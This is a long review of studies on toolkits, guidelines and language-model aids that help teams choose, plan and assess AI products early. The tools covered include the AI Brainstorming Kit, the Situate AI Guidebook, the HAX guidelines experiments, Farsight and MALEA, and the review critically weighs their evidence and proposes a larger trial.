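Nur Yildirim, who led the interviews about Google's guidebook, also led development of the AI Brainstorming Kit at Carnegie Mellon University. *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts* (Yildirim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes four years of work on the kit. The team collected 40 AI features from 14 fields, including spam filters, weather prediction and résumé screening. They preferred features that appear in several companies' products, because these can presumably be built and pay for themselves.

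The researchers then sorted what these features do into eight capabilities. AI can estimate something about the present (how long a drive takes) or forecast the future (tomorrow's weather). It can compare items, detect a kind of thing (a face in a picture) or identify a particular one (Jane's face). It can also discover patterns, generate text or images, and act, for example by parking a car. The list leaves out how the models work, so a nurse or a product manager can use it too.

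According to the slides in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Brainstorming Kit*, teams should begin a session with 10 to 15 of the examples. People write down ideas alone, then work on them together. For each idea, they fill in a short template that covers the user's need, what the system has to work out, what data it requires and what it does with the answer.

In an early pilot, ten students thought up AI features for one familiar service, such as ride hailing, then saw the slides and did the same for another service. With the slides they drew on a wider range of capabilities, but the researchers judged that almost none of the ideas from either round would be easy to build. For example, several students wanted to predict which customers would cancel. Cancellations are annoying, but they are too uncertain to predict usefully.

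Yildirim and colleagues assessed how well each of their 40 examples had to work before people found it useful. They judged that 25 needed only moderate performance, meaning an accuracy below about 90%. They also considered how much expertise a person would need to do each example's task.

| | Moderate performance is enough | Performance must be excellent |
|---|---|---|
| **Task for an expert** | Translating a text | Finding cancer in a scan |
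| **Task that needs little expertise** | Counting steps | Unlocking a phone by face |

The researchers advise teams to look for ideas in the left-hand column. This is sensible, since a lower standard is easier to reach, but the count of 25 is weak support for it. The collection contains only features in common use, so it leaves out features that needed only moderate performance but still failed.

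### Two workshops in intensive care

The researchers next tried the examples on a real problem, how AI might improve intensive care. Their team of 22 consisted of ten healthcare professionals, mostly doctors and nurses, plus six data scientists and six specialists in design and human-computer interaction. The team held two workshops of about two hours each.

In the first workshop, the clinicians started from difficulties in their own work, as user-centred design recommends. Only about half of their ideas seemed useful for intensive care, and almost none were easy to build. One idea was to use AI to find the right dose of sedation for a patient on a ventilator. Too little leaves the patient in pain and too much can cause delirium, so the model would have to be excellent. Good enough data to train it may not exist.

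The second workshop opened with examples from outside medicine, mostly ones where moderate performance is enough. The designers asked the clinicians where something similar might help. A physician mentioned that Amazon ships and stocks goods that customers will probably order soon. Medicines sometimes take hours to arrive from the hospital pharmacy, so the group proposed predicting which ones the current patients would need the next day. If the system missed one, staff would order it as they do now. Yildirim and colleagues conclude that an error would never leave the ward worse off, although somebody would have to pay for or return medicines that no patient needed.

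At the end of each workshop, the team placed its ideas on a grid by impact and the effort needed to build them. Only the second workshop produced ideas that combined high impact with low effort. But the comparison favours that workshop, because its designers pushed back on any idea that needed near-perfect performance, which partly explains why the ideas were easier to build. The team had also already practised once, and it rated its own ideas. Yildirim and colleagues do not report building any of the ideas.

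They conclude that a user-centred mindset hindered the team because it led them to problems that AI solves badly. This holds for a team that has already decided to use AI, but a hospital that has not might be glad to learn that its most serious problems need something other than AI.

The examples also need updating. *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models* (2025) notes that earlier work deals almost entirely with narrow AI, meaning models built for one kind of task. A team using a general-purpose language model could keep the kit's procedure but would have to find out for itself what the model does acceptably well.

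### Sorting six concepts by risk and benefit

A grid of impact and effort has no obvious place for ethical risk, since a harmful product can be easy to build. Jung and colleagues therefore used a grid of benefit and risk. They tried it with 15 professionals who had at least two years' experience of developing AI products, including designers, data scientists, a product manager and business strategists. The invitation didn't mention ethics, so the study was less likely to attract only people who already cared about it.

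The participants formed four teams and met online for 90 minutes, playing the staff of a fictional education company. The researchers gave them six concepts, each summarised on a card. The card described what the system would do and what data it needed, and listed who would pay for, use and provide it, and who else it would affect. Participants first worked alone, rating each concept in about five minutes by answering 15 questions with "high", "medium" or "low".

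| Group of questions | Business and technical questions | Questions about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Would people want it? | Value to users and payers, revenue, how often people would use it | Harm to users or others |
| Can we build it? | Quality of data, minimum performance, frequency of errors | Harmful biases, cost of errors, misuse |
| Can we afford it? | Cost of building and running it | Indirect harm to society, such as job losses |

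Jung and colleagues put the questions about harm among the commercial ones because companies often treat ethics as extra work and drop it when time is short. The team then compared everyone's ratings, discussed the disagreements and placed the concept on the grid.

All four teams put the same two concepts in the corner for high risk and low benefit. One would use classroom cameras, test scores and student evaluations to grade teachers, so that school districts could decide whom to lay off. The other would watch students' faces, eyes and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The teams generally favoured an AI careers adviser and an assistant that answers programming students' questions without giving them the code. They agreed less consistently on a tool for marking essays and an app for writing stories.

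Ethical concerns influenced these choices. Participants expected the system for grading teachers to benefit school administrators but decided that the danger to teachers mattered more, even though teachers would neither buy nor use it. For the exam monitor, they pointed out that nervous behaviour varies between cultures and that a false accusation could damage a student's relationship with the school.

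However, the participants also had practical reasons to reject both systems. They expected teachers to resist being graded by AI and thought the grading system would cost more to run than it was worth. They also thought the exam monitor would be expensive and doubted that it was technically feasible. Nobody had to give up a product that seemed both profitable and harmful, which would have been a harder test of whether ethics can change a commercial decision.

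Teams agreed quickly on risks but took longer over benefits, because people kept asking "but benefits for whom?" The programming assistant might save a university money while depriving student tutors of income and experience. A single position on the grid can't show both effects, nor can it show the conditions a benefit depends on. Participants warned that the careers adviser might repeat old biases about gender and race, and said that its benefits depended on solving this. The teams still generally placed it at low risk, so a company that kept only the grid would lose the warning.

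Besides accepting or rejecting concepts, participants suggested changes to them. One said the essay tool could show teachers examples for comparison instead of giving marks. Such suggestions are a good reason to hold the discussion early, when changing the product requires only a new description.

The agreement between teams is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had chosen concepts with a wide range of risks, taking the dangerous ones from a database of AI incidents, and a third of the questions were about harm. Without a comparison group, we can't know whether teams in an ordinary meeting would have rejected the same two concepts. Only one team included data scientists, and another consisted of three designers and a business strategist, so some answers to "Can we build it?" must have been guesses. Teams also had only ten minutes to discuss and place three concepts.

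Most participants said that in their jobs they had no say in which new products their organisation made. Those who did described board members and investors overruling them in favour of ambitious, fashionable ideas, while people from start-ups said they dropped whatever they couldn't build quickly. This limits what any selection tool can achieve, because a team can sort its concepts well and still have to build the one its investors like.

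### Helping a public agency to say no

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a fraud detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before it discovered the system had wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of why agencies need to consider earlier whether to build a system at all. Most toolkits for responsible AI assume someone has already decided to build the system.

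They designed their guidebook over eight months with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups. The participants included agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and advocates, some of whose organisations support parents harmed by the child welfare system. In interviews and design sessions, they worked out what an agency should discuss before it develops a proposed tool. The result was 132 questions in four groups:

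- the goals and intended use of the system
- societal and legal considerations
- the limits of the data and the model
- how the organisation would govern the system

Workshops with these toolkits might lead an agency planning a fraud detector to ask who could lose benefits by mistake, whether old records show who really committed fraud, and who is allowed to switch the system off.

The guidebook helps agencies decide against a proposal mainly by bringing people with different views together early. Agencies often don't examine the limits of their data until they have invested in an idea and are reluctant to consider others. Participants also favoured questions that reveal disagreements, for example about what problem the tool should solve or what a "fair" decision is. A frontline worker who thinks the proposal addresses the wrong problem can then say so before anyone has spent money on it.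 The agency can stop, go ahead, or go ahead only under certain conditions.

Discussing each question for only five minutes would take 11 hours, so an agency would probably have to spread the questions over several meetings or choose among them. If it discussed only some, it could easily skip the ones most likely to end the project.

A list of what AI can do is not enough to decide what to build. One of the 40 examples in the AI Brainstorming Kit is child welfare risk assessment, and Kawakami and colleagues report that a tool of this kind in Allegheny County drew heavy criticism for worsening biases against Black and disabled communities. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that their kit does not cover potential harms. A team could use the kit to find ideas and the guidebook's questions to examine the serious candidates, though no study has tested this combination.

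The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, but Kawakami, Coston and colleagues' *Situate AI Guidebook* website lists only the 2024 paper and a first version labelled as work in progress. The published evidence therefore shows what agency staff and advocates want to discuss, but not whether the guidebook has helped agencies stop bad projects or improve good ones.

### Value and harm cards in designers' own software

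*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-part toolkit that combines ideas about what AI can do with questions about what it should do. The first part is a library, adapted from the AI Brainstorming Kit, that explains the same eight capabilities. The second is a set of 24 cards about values and harms. Fourteen describe good experiences that a product should support, and ten describe harms that it should guard against. The third is a blank "tension map", on which the designer places two of these cards along the axes to see where a concept falls between them.

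The first version was a separate website without the map. Thirty designers watched two videos about it and completed a survey. On seven-point scales, they rated its usefulness 6.47 on average, but their likelihood of adopting it 5.57. Twenty-six hesitated because they would have to leave their usual collaboration software. Twenty-one also objected to using sliders to score a concept against each value, and one asked, "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?"

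The researchers therefore removed the sliders and moved the toolkit into FigJam, a shared online whiteboard that many designers already use for brainstorming. Designers can now put a card beside a sketch and leave it there for colleagues to see. Farsight, which shows people possible harms as they write prompts, also appears where they already work. It is unknown whether the move to FigJam increased adoption, because participants in the next study were asked to use the toolkit and did not choose it themselves.

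In that study, 12 designers each spent about 45 minutes developing a concept, either for students' well-being or for connecting people in cities. One sketched a system that suggested breaks when it detected stress. Putting the autonomy card next to the creativity support card made the designer realise that the system was taking a decision away from the student, and the designer reworked the whole concept. Another planned a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood. The tension map led this designer to ask whether people who all see a different neighbourhood really live together, so the designer added a shared feed.

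These changes are substantial, but the student brief encouraged them by telling designers to centre "values such as autonomy, empathy, and well-being", so it is hard to credit the cards alone with raising the subject. Still, the designer of the stress detector had read that sentence and noticed the conflict only after placing the two cards together, so the cards may help people apply a value they already accept in principle.

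Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that designers who saw the harm cards in the first ten minutes made more major revisions than those who saw them later (3.26 on average, against 1.84). These figures are doubtful, though they would otherwise be direct evidence for asking early. The paper gives no group sizes, and whole-number counts from groups drawn from only 12 people can't produce those averages. The designers also chose when to look at the cards, so the early group may already have been more interested in harm. To illustrate the early effect, the paper quotes a designer who spent "the first 15 minutes or so" thinking only about features, which is longer than the ten-minute cutoff.

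### From a good workshop to a finished product

Participants liked all these tools and raised serious concerns while using them. The studies ended with ideas, positions on a grid, lists of questions or sketches, and none followed a concept to a finished product. Only the pilot with students and the two workshops in intensive care included a comparison with people working without the tool, so in the other studies it's unclear how many of the concerns would have come up anyway.

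The four toolkits do not provide fully independent evidence. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon led three of the projects, which share some authors, and the fourth reused the first project's capabilities. In each case, the people who designed the toolkit also studied it.

It would be difficult to test a selection tool properly because its main benefit may be stopping teams from building poor products. Researchers would need to have some teams choose without the tool, and record the concepts that all teams rejected as well as those they built. After a year or two, they could check how many of each group's products were being used, and how many had needed expensive changes for reasons foreseeable at the start. They would also have to look for good ideas among the rejected concepts, since a team that rejected everything would have no failures.

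### Designers who imagine users

The intensive-care workshops included people who would have used the products. This mattered for the pharmacy idea because an outside designer might never have learned that medicines took hours to arrive. The workshops also show that users can contribute without giving up weeks of their time. But no patients took part, even though some ideas, such as choosing a dose of sedation, would have affected them most.

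Jung and colleagues' participants had to imagine how teachers and students would react. They may well have been right that teachers would hate being graded by cameras, but some teachers might have thought their existing evaluations even less fair. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues deliberately gave designers a topic outside their professional field. This kind of exercise can reveal contradictions in a concept, but not whether a stressed student would want the product. The Situate AI Guidebook comes closer to involving the people affected, since frontline workers and community advocates helped to write its questions. However, an agency could still discuss those questions without inviting either group.

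Substitutes are common elsewhere too. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analyses 56 publications on participatory AI and draws on interviews with 12 of their authors. In one project, educators were asked to think like children. In another, a participant trained a model of their preferences, which would then vote on their behalf on how to share out resources, even if they later changed their mind.

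Delgado and colleagues found practical reasons why participation is limited. One interviewee called full participation "an absurd argument", because a person who took part in every decision would have no time left for their own life. The project's owners also usually decided who counted as a stakeholder and what role each person played. In some public projects, the law already required a risk assessment tool, so the people it affected could discuss how the agency would use it but not whether it should exist. Inviting users to a concept workshop achieves little if the organisers have ruled out dropping the concept.

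Public bodies have begun to publish advice on involving people outside the project. One example is NYC OTI's *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (2025). GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the need with a pavement that lacks dropped kerbs. Wheelchair users immediately notice this problem, which people who walk easily may never notice, and adding dropped kerbs also helps parents with pushchairs.

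Language models can now simulate users as a cheaper substitute for real participants. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* suggests that AI-generated personas can help a team plan its engagement with the public, for example by finding obvious faults in a draft survey. The brainstorming tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) can suggest risks tailored to particular personas, which may help a team think of people it had forgotten and could then invite. A persona is less likely than a real person to supply unexpected details, such as the Alaskan court's discovery that its testers were tired of the chatbot's condolences.

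## Controlled experiments on guidelines, ethics codes and language-model prompts

In a controlled experiment, researchers give people different versions of something and compare the results. Most of the workshop studies did not do this. Researchers have run such experiments on Microsoft's guidelines, a professional code of ethics and a tool that shows prompt writers possible harms. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than participants' impressions, but they used short tasks and imaginary products rather than real projects.

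### How 168 recommendations became 18 guidelines

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) drew up the 18 guidelines that the HAX Workbook helps teams plan for, and published them in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. According to Microsoft's web page of the same title, the company was responding to practitioners, one of whom had complained that "there aren't any real rules and we don't have a lot of tools".

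The researchers collected 168 recommendations from companies, articles and academic papers, and grouped them into 35 ideas. They dropped those that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product or not specific to AI, which left 20. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of each in 13 products and features. They merged some guidelines, split others and removed a few that they could rarely see in use, ending up with 18. Finally, 49 practitioners, mostly designers and researchers, tried out the 18 guidelines on 20 popular products, and the team reworded those that had confused people.

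Three of the guidelines, with examples that the practitioners found, are:

- **Make clear how well the system can do what it can do.** A music app hedged its recommendations with "we think you'll like".
- **Support efficient correction.** A voice assistant displayed the reminder it had just created, with the words "Tap to Edit".
- **Mitigate social biases.** A navigation app broke this guideline by offering no way to set a walking speed, and so assumed that everyone was healthy.

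This procedure favoured advice about what is visible on a screen. For example, Amershi and colleagues removed "be especially conservative in the beginning" because it was hard to observe in an interface, although they considered it important for the model. Advice to check whether anybody needs the product would presumably have been removed for the same reason, which may be one reason the guidelines help more with designing a product than with choosing which product to build.

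The practitioners reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because the researchers had asked for examples of both. Practitioners rated the guidelines on bias and social norms as the least clear. One practitioner thought that bias could not affect a navigation app at all, while another noticed the problem with walking speed in the same type of product. A team can therefore have the right guideline and still overlook the people it is meant to protect.

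### Comparing products that exist only on paper

Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, ran 18 experiments, one for each guideline. In each, about 72 people read short descriptions of two imaginary products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. In one experiment, both products gave feedback on practice presentations. One told users that it would comment on their speed, filler words and inappropriate words, while the other said only that it would "help you improve your presentation style".

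Everyone read both descriptions, in random order. Half the participants also read that the products worked well "most of the time", and the other half that they "sometimes" did. Participants rated each product on 13 seven-point scales, including how in control they felt, how much they trusted the product and how high its quality seemed. They then said which product they would rather use and why.

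Two of the experiments failed because participants did not perceive the intended difference. The other 16 had 1,043 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check. Of these, 904 (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. Here are seven of the 16 results.

| What the product that followed the guideline did | Preferred it | Ratings that significantly improved (of 13) |
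|---|---|---|
| Offered an explanation of the charts it suggested | 98% | 12 |
| Showed doctors and chief executives of different genders and skin colours in image searches | 94% | 13 |
| Let users change a slide layout it had suggested | 93% | 13 |
| Listed recent files when the user attached one to an email | 87% | 1 |
| Stated exactly what its presentation coach would do | 86% | 0 |
| Held back email notifications when the user was busy | 81% | 11 |
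| Defined acronyms as the user's workplace used them | 61% | 0 |

In the other nine experiments, between 74% and 97% of participants preferred the product that followed the guideline, and at least two ratings improved significantly. Only the guideline about showing relevant information, which the researchers tested with the acronyms, had no clear benefit on either measure. Forty people preferred the tailored definitions and 26 preferred the standard dictionary. Chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in ten. Some of the 26 worried about privacy, while others wanted to see every definition and choose for themselves. Each experiment used a different product or feature, so the table can't show that explanations matter more than, say, diverse search results.

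Li and colleagues also recommend stating clearly what a system can do, "without reservations", although none of the 13 ratings improved significantly. Participants strongly preferred the more specific presentation coach, but 12 seemed to prefer it because they expected more detailed feedback. The researchers had meant the two coaches to be equally capable, so a clearer description may have raised expectations instead of correcting them.

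The design of the comparisons also tended to favour the guidelines. In several experiments, one product had a useful button or setting that the other lacked, and participants did not have to accept a higher price, a later release or a worse product to get it. A team that uses the HAX Workbook has to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and the experiments provide evidence only about the benefits.

Participants trusted the product more when told that an explanation was available, even though they never saw one. This is slightly worrying because a company could exploit the effect by adding an uninformative explanation.

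One failed experiment may be more useful to designers than some of the successful ones. It changed "designs you will like" to "designs you might like" to test the guideline on making clear how well a system works. Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the two products apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. This casts doubt on the music app's "we think you'll like", which a practitioner in the earlier study considered a clear application of the guideline. A transcription service that told journalists a transcript "might" be accurate would probably prompt few of them to check it.

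### What the average user hides

In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the answers of 1,016 participants in these experiments who had also completed a questionnaire about how they approach technology. It covered five traits, including attitude to risk, confidence with computers and whether a person learns by following a process or by tinkering. The researchers found 112 differences that did not show in the averages, for example between people who avoid technological risks and people who accept them. With 16 experiments, 13 ratings and five traits, there are over 1,000 possible comparisons, so some of the 112 may be due to chance. Even so, a feature can raise the average rating while doing little for cautious users, and a team would miss this if it looked only at the average.

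### Testing the advice rather than the teams

Li and colleagues' participants were in the position of customers. They read about decisions already made and didn't plan, design or build anything. Their answers are evidence that people would like products that follow most of the guidelines, but not that teams given the guidelines will follow them, or that following them will make a team ask about its users earlier. In 2020, Wright and colleagues pointed out that many company guidelines are aspirations and called for research on how closely companies follow them.

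The method may be more directly useful for early planning than the results, because a team can use it before it has a dataset or a model. The transcription start-up could describe one service that underlines doubtful words and another that doesn't, and ask people which they would use. At the rates Li and colleagues paid, 72 participants would cost about $375 plus the platform's fees. Journalists or court reporters would be harder to recruit than the researchers' crowd workers, 82% of whom supported the development of AI. Reading that a product "sometimes made mistakes" is also a poor substitute for using it. In most of the experiments, the statement about how well the product worked did not change the effect of following the guideline. Li and colleagues suspect that a sentence could not convey the frustration of using an unreliable product.

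### A code of ethics and 11 scenarios

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a large professional association for computing, and compared their responses to 11 short ethical scenarios with those of a control group. At the time, the ACM was updating its code for the first time since 1992.

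ACM's code had no measurable effect. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State News (2018) that maintaining a code was still "an admirable thing for ACM to do", but that the profession needed to find out what would promote ethical behaviour.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the 168 participants were divided evenly, the groups' yes-or-no answers to a single scenario would have had to differ by about 20 percentage points for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. Still, the result suggests that a code won't transform developers' decisions. The participants were also deciding alone and on paper. A code might help more when a developer has to justify an objection to a manager, much as some designers cited Google's guidebook to win arguments.

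The researchers also asked whether participants knew of relevant news stories. According to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research, people who knew a story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. This comparison involved very few people and was not randomised, and developers who follow such stories may already care more about ethics. Still, it suggested that specific cases might influence people more than general principles. A later tool showed such stories next to the prompts people were writing.

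### Farsight and the harms beside the prompt

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed a tool called Farsight for people who build AI products by writing prompts. Many of these people are not AI specialists, and they may never hold a planning meeting where someone could introduce a checklist. Before building the tool, the researchers spoke to ten Google employees who had experience writing prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts, compared with none of the six without it.

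Farsight analyses the prompt and displays a symbol that warns of possible risks. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with news reports about incidents involving similar products, and with possible uses and harms generated by a language model. From there, the user can open a tree diagram that links each use to the people it affects, and those people to the ways they could be harmed. Users can edit every part of the tree or ask for more suggestions. For a prompt that detects toxic comments, for example, one suggested use was screening job applicants, and one suggested harm was unfairly rejecting some of them.

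In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 42 people at Google to one of three tools, subject to the participants' availability. Fourteen used Farsight, and 14 used Farsight Lite, a simpler version that named only one affected group for each use. The other 14 received a document that combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harm with a published list of 20 types of harm.

All participants first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then used their assigned tool on the toxic-comment detector, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Wang and colleagues compared each person's first and last lists to measure what people had learned rather than what the tool had written for them.

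| Tool used between the two lists | Average change in the number of harms listed |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Document | −0.14 |

The increases for the two versions of Farsight were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues tested each group's change separately and did not compare the groups, but the gap between them is large enough that a direct comparison would probably have confirmed it. They suggest that the document was tiring to read and may have left some people with less energy for the last task. After the ethics-code experiment, this is a second sign that giving people a text to read has little effect on what they do next.

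To find out whether the harms were better, the researchers had seven people with experience in responsible AI rate how likely and how severe each one was. The raters did not know which tool a participant had used, but four of them had co-written the paper. The average ratings did not change significantly, but the raters hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could have missed a real improvement or decline, so they do not justify Wang and colleagues' claim that the quality of the harms remained consistent.

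Participants' descriptions of how they had worked are better evidence of a change in quality. At first, most of them started by considering how the model could fail. After using any of the three tools, including the document, more of them started with who would use the product and for what. One participant described moving from an "engineering" perspective to thinking about the people who would be affected. User-centred design aims for a similar shift, which a count of harms doesn't capture.

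The news reports were less popular than Farsight's other features. Some participants found the incidents irrelevant to their prompts or did not want to spend time reading articles. The earlier finding about news stories concerned stories people already knew, so this result doesn't refute it, but it suggests that adding a few headlines to a tool won't have the same effect.

Several participants proposed safeguards, such as letting people appeal if the detector removed their comments, and one said they would reconsider whether to continue with the feature. But the products were the researchers' own examples, so no participant had to abandon a real one. Participants also did the last task soon after using the tool, and the researchers had asked for as many harms as possible. It is unknown whether participants thought about harms a month later without being asked.

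### Language models as stakeholders and ethics advocates

Farsight's language model makes suggestions to a person. In other systems, language models do more of the requirements work and also stand in for the people an engineer would normally consult. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) describes an earlier system called MARE, in which one agent plays the stakeholders, another collects their needs, and others model, check and document the requirements. Like an AI-generated persona, the agent that plays the stakeholders is unlikely to supply the unexpected details that real people do.

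Other researchers plan to have AI deal with real stakeholders. In *Towards Human-AI Synergy in Requirements Engineering*, Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2025) propose that AI help gather people's first requirements and mark ambiguous ones for a human analyst. Their prototype covers a later step, in which language models suggest how to test an existing requirement. They have not yet reported how well it works.

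Yamani and colleagues built and tested a system of their own, MALEA, which drafts ethics requirements. It consists of four agents, all running on the same Gemini model with different instructions, and works as follows:

1. Somebody enters a short description of the planned product.
2. The "requirements engineer" agent drafts at least five user stories about ethics, each with conditions that a tester could check.
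3. The "quality assurance" agent looks for requirements that are ambiguous or combine several demands, and the requirements engineer revises them.
4. The "ethics advocate" agent criticises the draft with regard to transparency, fairness and data, and the requirements engineer revises it again.
5. Once both critics have approved the draft, or have each responded twice, the "documentation" agent prints the result.

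The researchers tried MALEA on a detector of fake Arabic product reviews and an app that translates Saudi Sign Language into text. They compared its output with that of a single prompt to the same model and with requirements from interviews. For each product, they interviewed one researcher who had worked on it. The interviews lasted 30 to 40 minutes and used 12 of the ECCOLA ethics cards.

| | MALEA | Single prompt |
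|---|---|---|
| Interview requirements it also produced, review detector (of 8) | 7 | 6 |
| Interview requirements it also produced, sign-language app (of 13) | 7 | 8 |
| Relevant requirements found by neither the interview nor the other method | 16 | 5 |

Overall, each method reproduced 14 of the 21 interview requirements, so the debate between agents did not increase the number reproduced. Yamani and colleagues nevertheless report a recall of 81% for MALEA and 75% for the single prompt. Those figures appear to count every generated statement that matched an interview requirement, even when several matched the same one. For the review detector, for example, 18 of MALEA's statements matched the interview but covered only seven different requirements.

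MALEA's advantage is its 16 additional requirements, which included an opt-out and features for people with different cognitive and sensory abilities. But the research team itself judged which requirements matched and were relevant, and the interviewees approved only the lists from their own interviews. No deaf person or online shopper took part, so nobody confirmed that users needed any of the 16. The interviews are also an imperfect standard, because two researchers describing their own products may have missed much of what users would have mentioned.

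Both methods omitted important requirements, such as a signed consent form from people who supplied sign-language data. Results also varied between runs. The single prompt once produced a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, which was sensible for a Saudi app, but it did not do so consistently when the researchers repeated it. They evaluated only one run for each product, so another run might have given different figures.

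Yamani and colleagues consider it a strength that MALEA often turned vague statements into testable ones, such as a requirement to answer every appeal within 72 hours. A tester can check this, but nobody had found out whether 72 hours suits the people who would appeal. Elsewhere, MALEA left a placeholder for the team to fill in, such as a maximum gap between groups of "Z %". The placeholder is less impressive but probably more useful, because a team can easily accept a plausible number without discussing it. The researchers warn that companies might use such a tool to look ethical without consulting anybody.

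### How far practitioners trust AI with elicitation

*AI for Requirements Engineering* (2025) surveyed 55 software practitioners, of whom 32 (58%) already used AI in requirements work. 36% thought AI could automate significant parts of elicitation under human supervision. Only one person, who did not use AI for requirements, thought AI could do elicitation alone.

Overall, 36% held this view, but the share was 53% among those who used AI and 13% among those who did not. The researchers suggest that experience with AI persuades people. People who already expected AI to work well may also have been the first to adopt it, and a survey at one point in time can't separate the two explanations. The researchers recruited respondents through professional groups and personal contacts, and only one respondent was a requirements engineer.

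Of the 32 who used AI, 26 had a person review and approve its suggestions, but only 12 told users when AI was assisting with requirements. A reviewer on the team can catch a badly written requirement, but checking whether a need is real would usually require asking someone who is supposed to have it.

Li and Ren (2026) found a similar division by task in their master's thesis, *Defining AI Roles in Requirements Elicitation and Analysis*, which drew on six interviews and 67 survey responses. Practitioners were most willing to let AI summarise, extract and organise material. They preferred to have people talk to stakeholders, interpret unstated needs and decide between competing demands. AI rarely worked alone, and respondents considered that arrangement the riskiest. They trusted AI more when its output was easy to check.

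That rule seems reasonable. An engineer can check a summary against the interview it came from, but can't check a simulated user's wishes without hearing from real users. However, these surveys measure opinions rather than AI's accuracy, and practitioners may trust AI too much with summaries, where a missing sentence is easy to overlook.

### From longer lists to better products

These studies measured four kinds of outcome, which lie at different distances from what users would notice.

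| Outcome | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More items listed | Wang and colleagues; Yamani and colleagues | Farsight's users listed two to three more harms, and MALEA added 16 requirements |
| Better items | Wang and colleagues; Yamani and colleagues | No clear change in rated harms, and no users judged the requirements |
| Changed decisions | McNamara and colleagues | No measurable effect on answers to scenarios |
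| Better products | Li and colleagues | People preferred most of the described products that followed a guideline |

The evidence is strongest for longer lists of harms, which are the easiest outcome to produce because a language model can generate as many as requested. Li and colleagues came closest to measuring whether products improved, but they started from products that already followed the guidelines. None of the four studies shows that a team that received help early went on to build a better product.

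A tool that adds harms to a team's list can still prevent few problems. Suppose it adds three harms, one of which is a real problem that the team would otherwise have missed. If teams act on one in five such problems, and their action works half the time, the tool prevents 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 problems per project. Suppose a second tool finds half as many real problems, but comes with a manager's promise to deal with them, so that teams act on four in five. It prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 problems per project. Counting only the harms listed would favour the first tool, even though the second prevents twice as many problems.

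### A trial from the first meeting to deployment

A decisive experiment would assign whole teams at random, because members of one team talk to each other and share decisions. It would have to start when a team has a budget and a rough aim but has not yet chosen a dataset, a prediction target or a model. Teams would fall into three groups:

- **Usual practice:** the team plans as it normally would.
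- **Extra meeting:** the team spends an additional half-day, say, discussing its users and the people the product affects, without any tool.
- **Tool:** the team spends the same half-day on the same subject with a catalogue, worksheet or other aid.

Comparing the extra meeting with usual practice would show whether the added time helps, and comparing the tool with the extra meeting would show whether the tool helps beyond the added time. The trials of requirements catalogues could not separate these effects. A fourth group could spend the half-day with real users, which might help more than any tool.

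The researchers would collect each team's plans before and after the meeting to see which decisions changed. After deployment, they would measure how well users completed their tasks, how error rates differed between groups of people, and how much work had gone into late changes that an early question could have prevented. People who did not design the tool should judge these results without knowing which group each team had been in. The analysis would have to include projects that teams cancelled, as in a test of a concept-selection tool.

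Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 40% of products normally need an expensive change after release because of something the team could have asked about earlier, and the tool reduces this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 350 teams in each group. If the tool cut the share to 20%, about 80 teams per group would be enough. Few companies start that many AI projects in a year, so the trial would probably need several companies, or a public body that funds many small projects.

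Abbasi and colleagues plan a much smaller study comparing AI-assisted and manual work on 20 user stories, measuring time, edits and errors. They then intend to follow one engineering team over a longer period. This would be a useful test of their prototype, but following a single team can't show what would have happened without the prototype.

A cheaper first step would be to give several dozen student or start-up teams the same brief, have them build products on an existing language model over a few weeks, and let real users try the results. The shared brief would make the products easier to compare, and a more precise measure, such as the share of tasks that users complete, would require fewer teams than a count of expensive changes. But students have no sales targets, and nobody overrules them in favour of an investor's idea, so the trial would mostly test whether the questions help people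 who are free to act on the answers.

Researchers running a trial with companies should therefore record in advance who can delay a release or stop a project, and then note whether that person attended the meeting. If the tool made no difference, they could check whether the teams had learned nothing new from its questions, or had found problems but lacked the authority to fix them.
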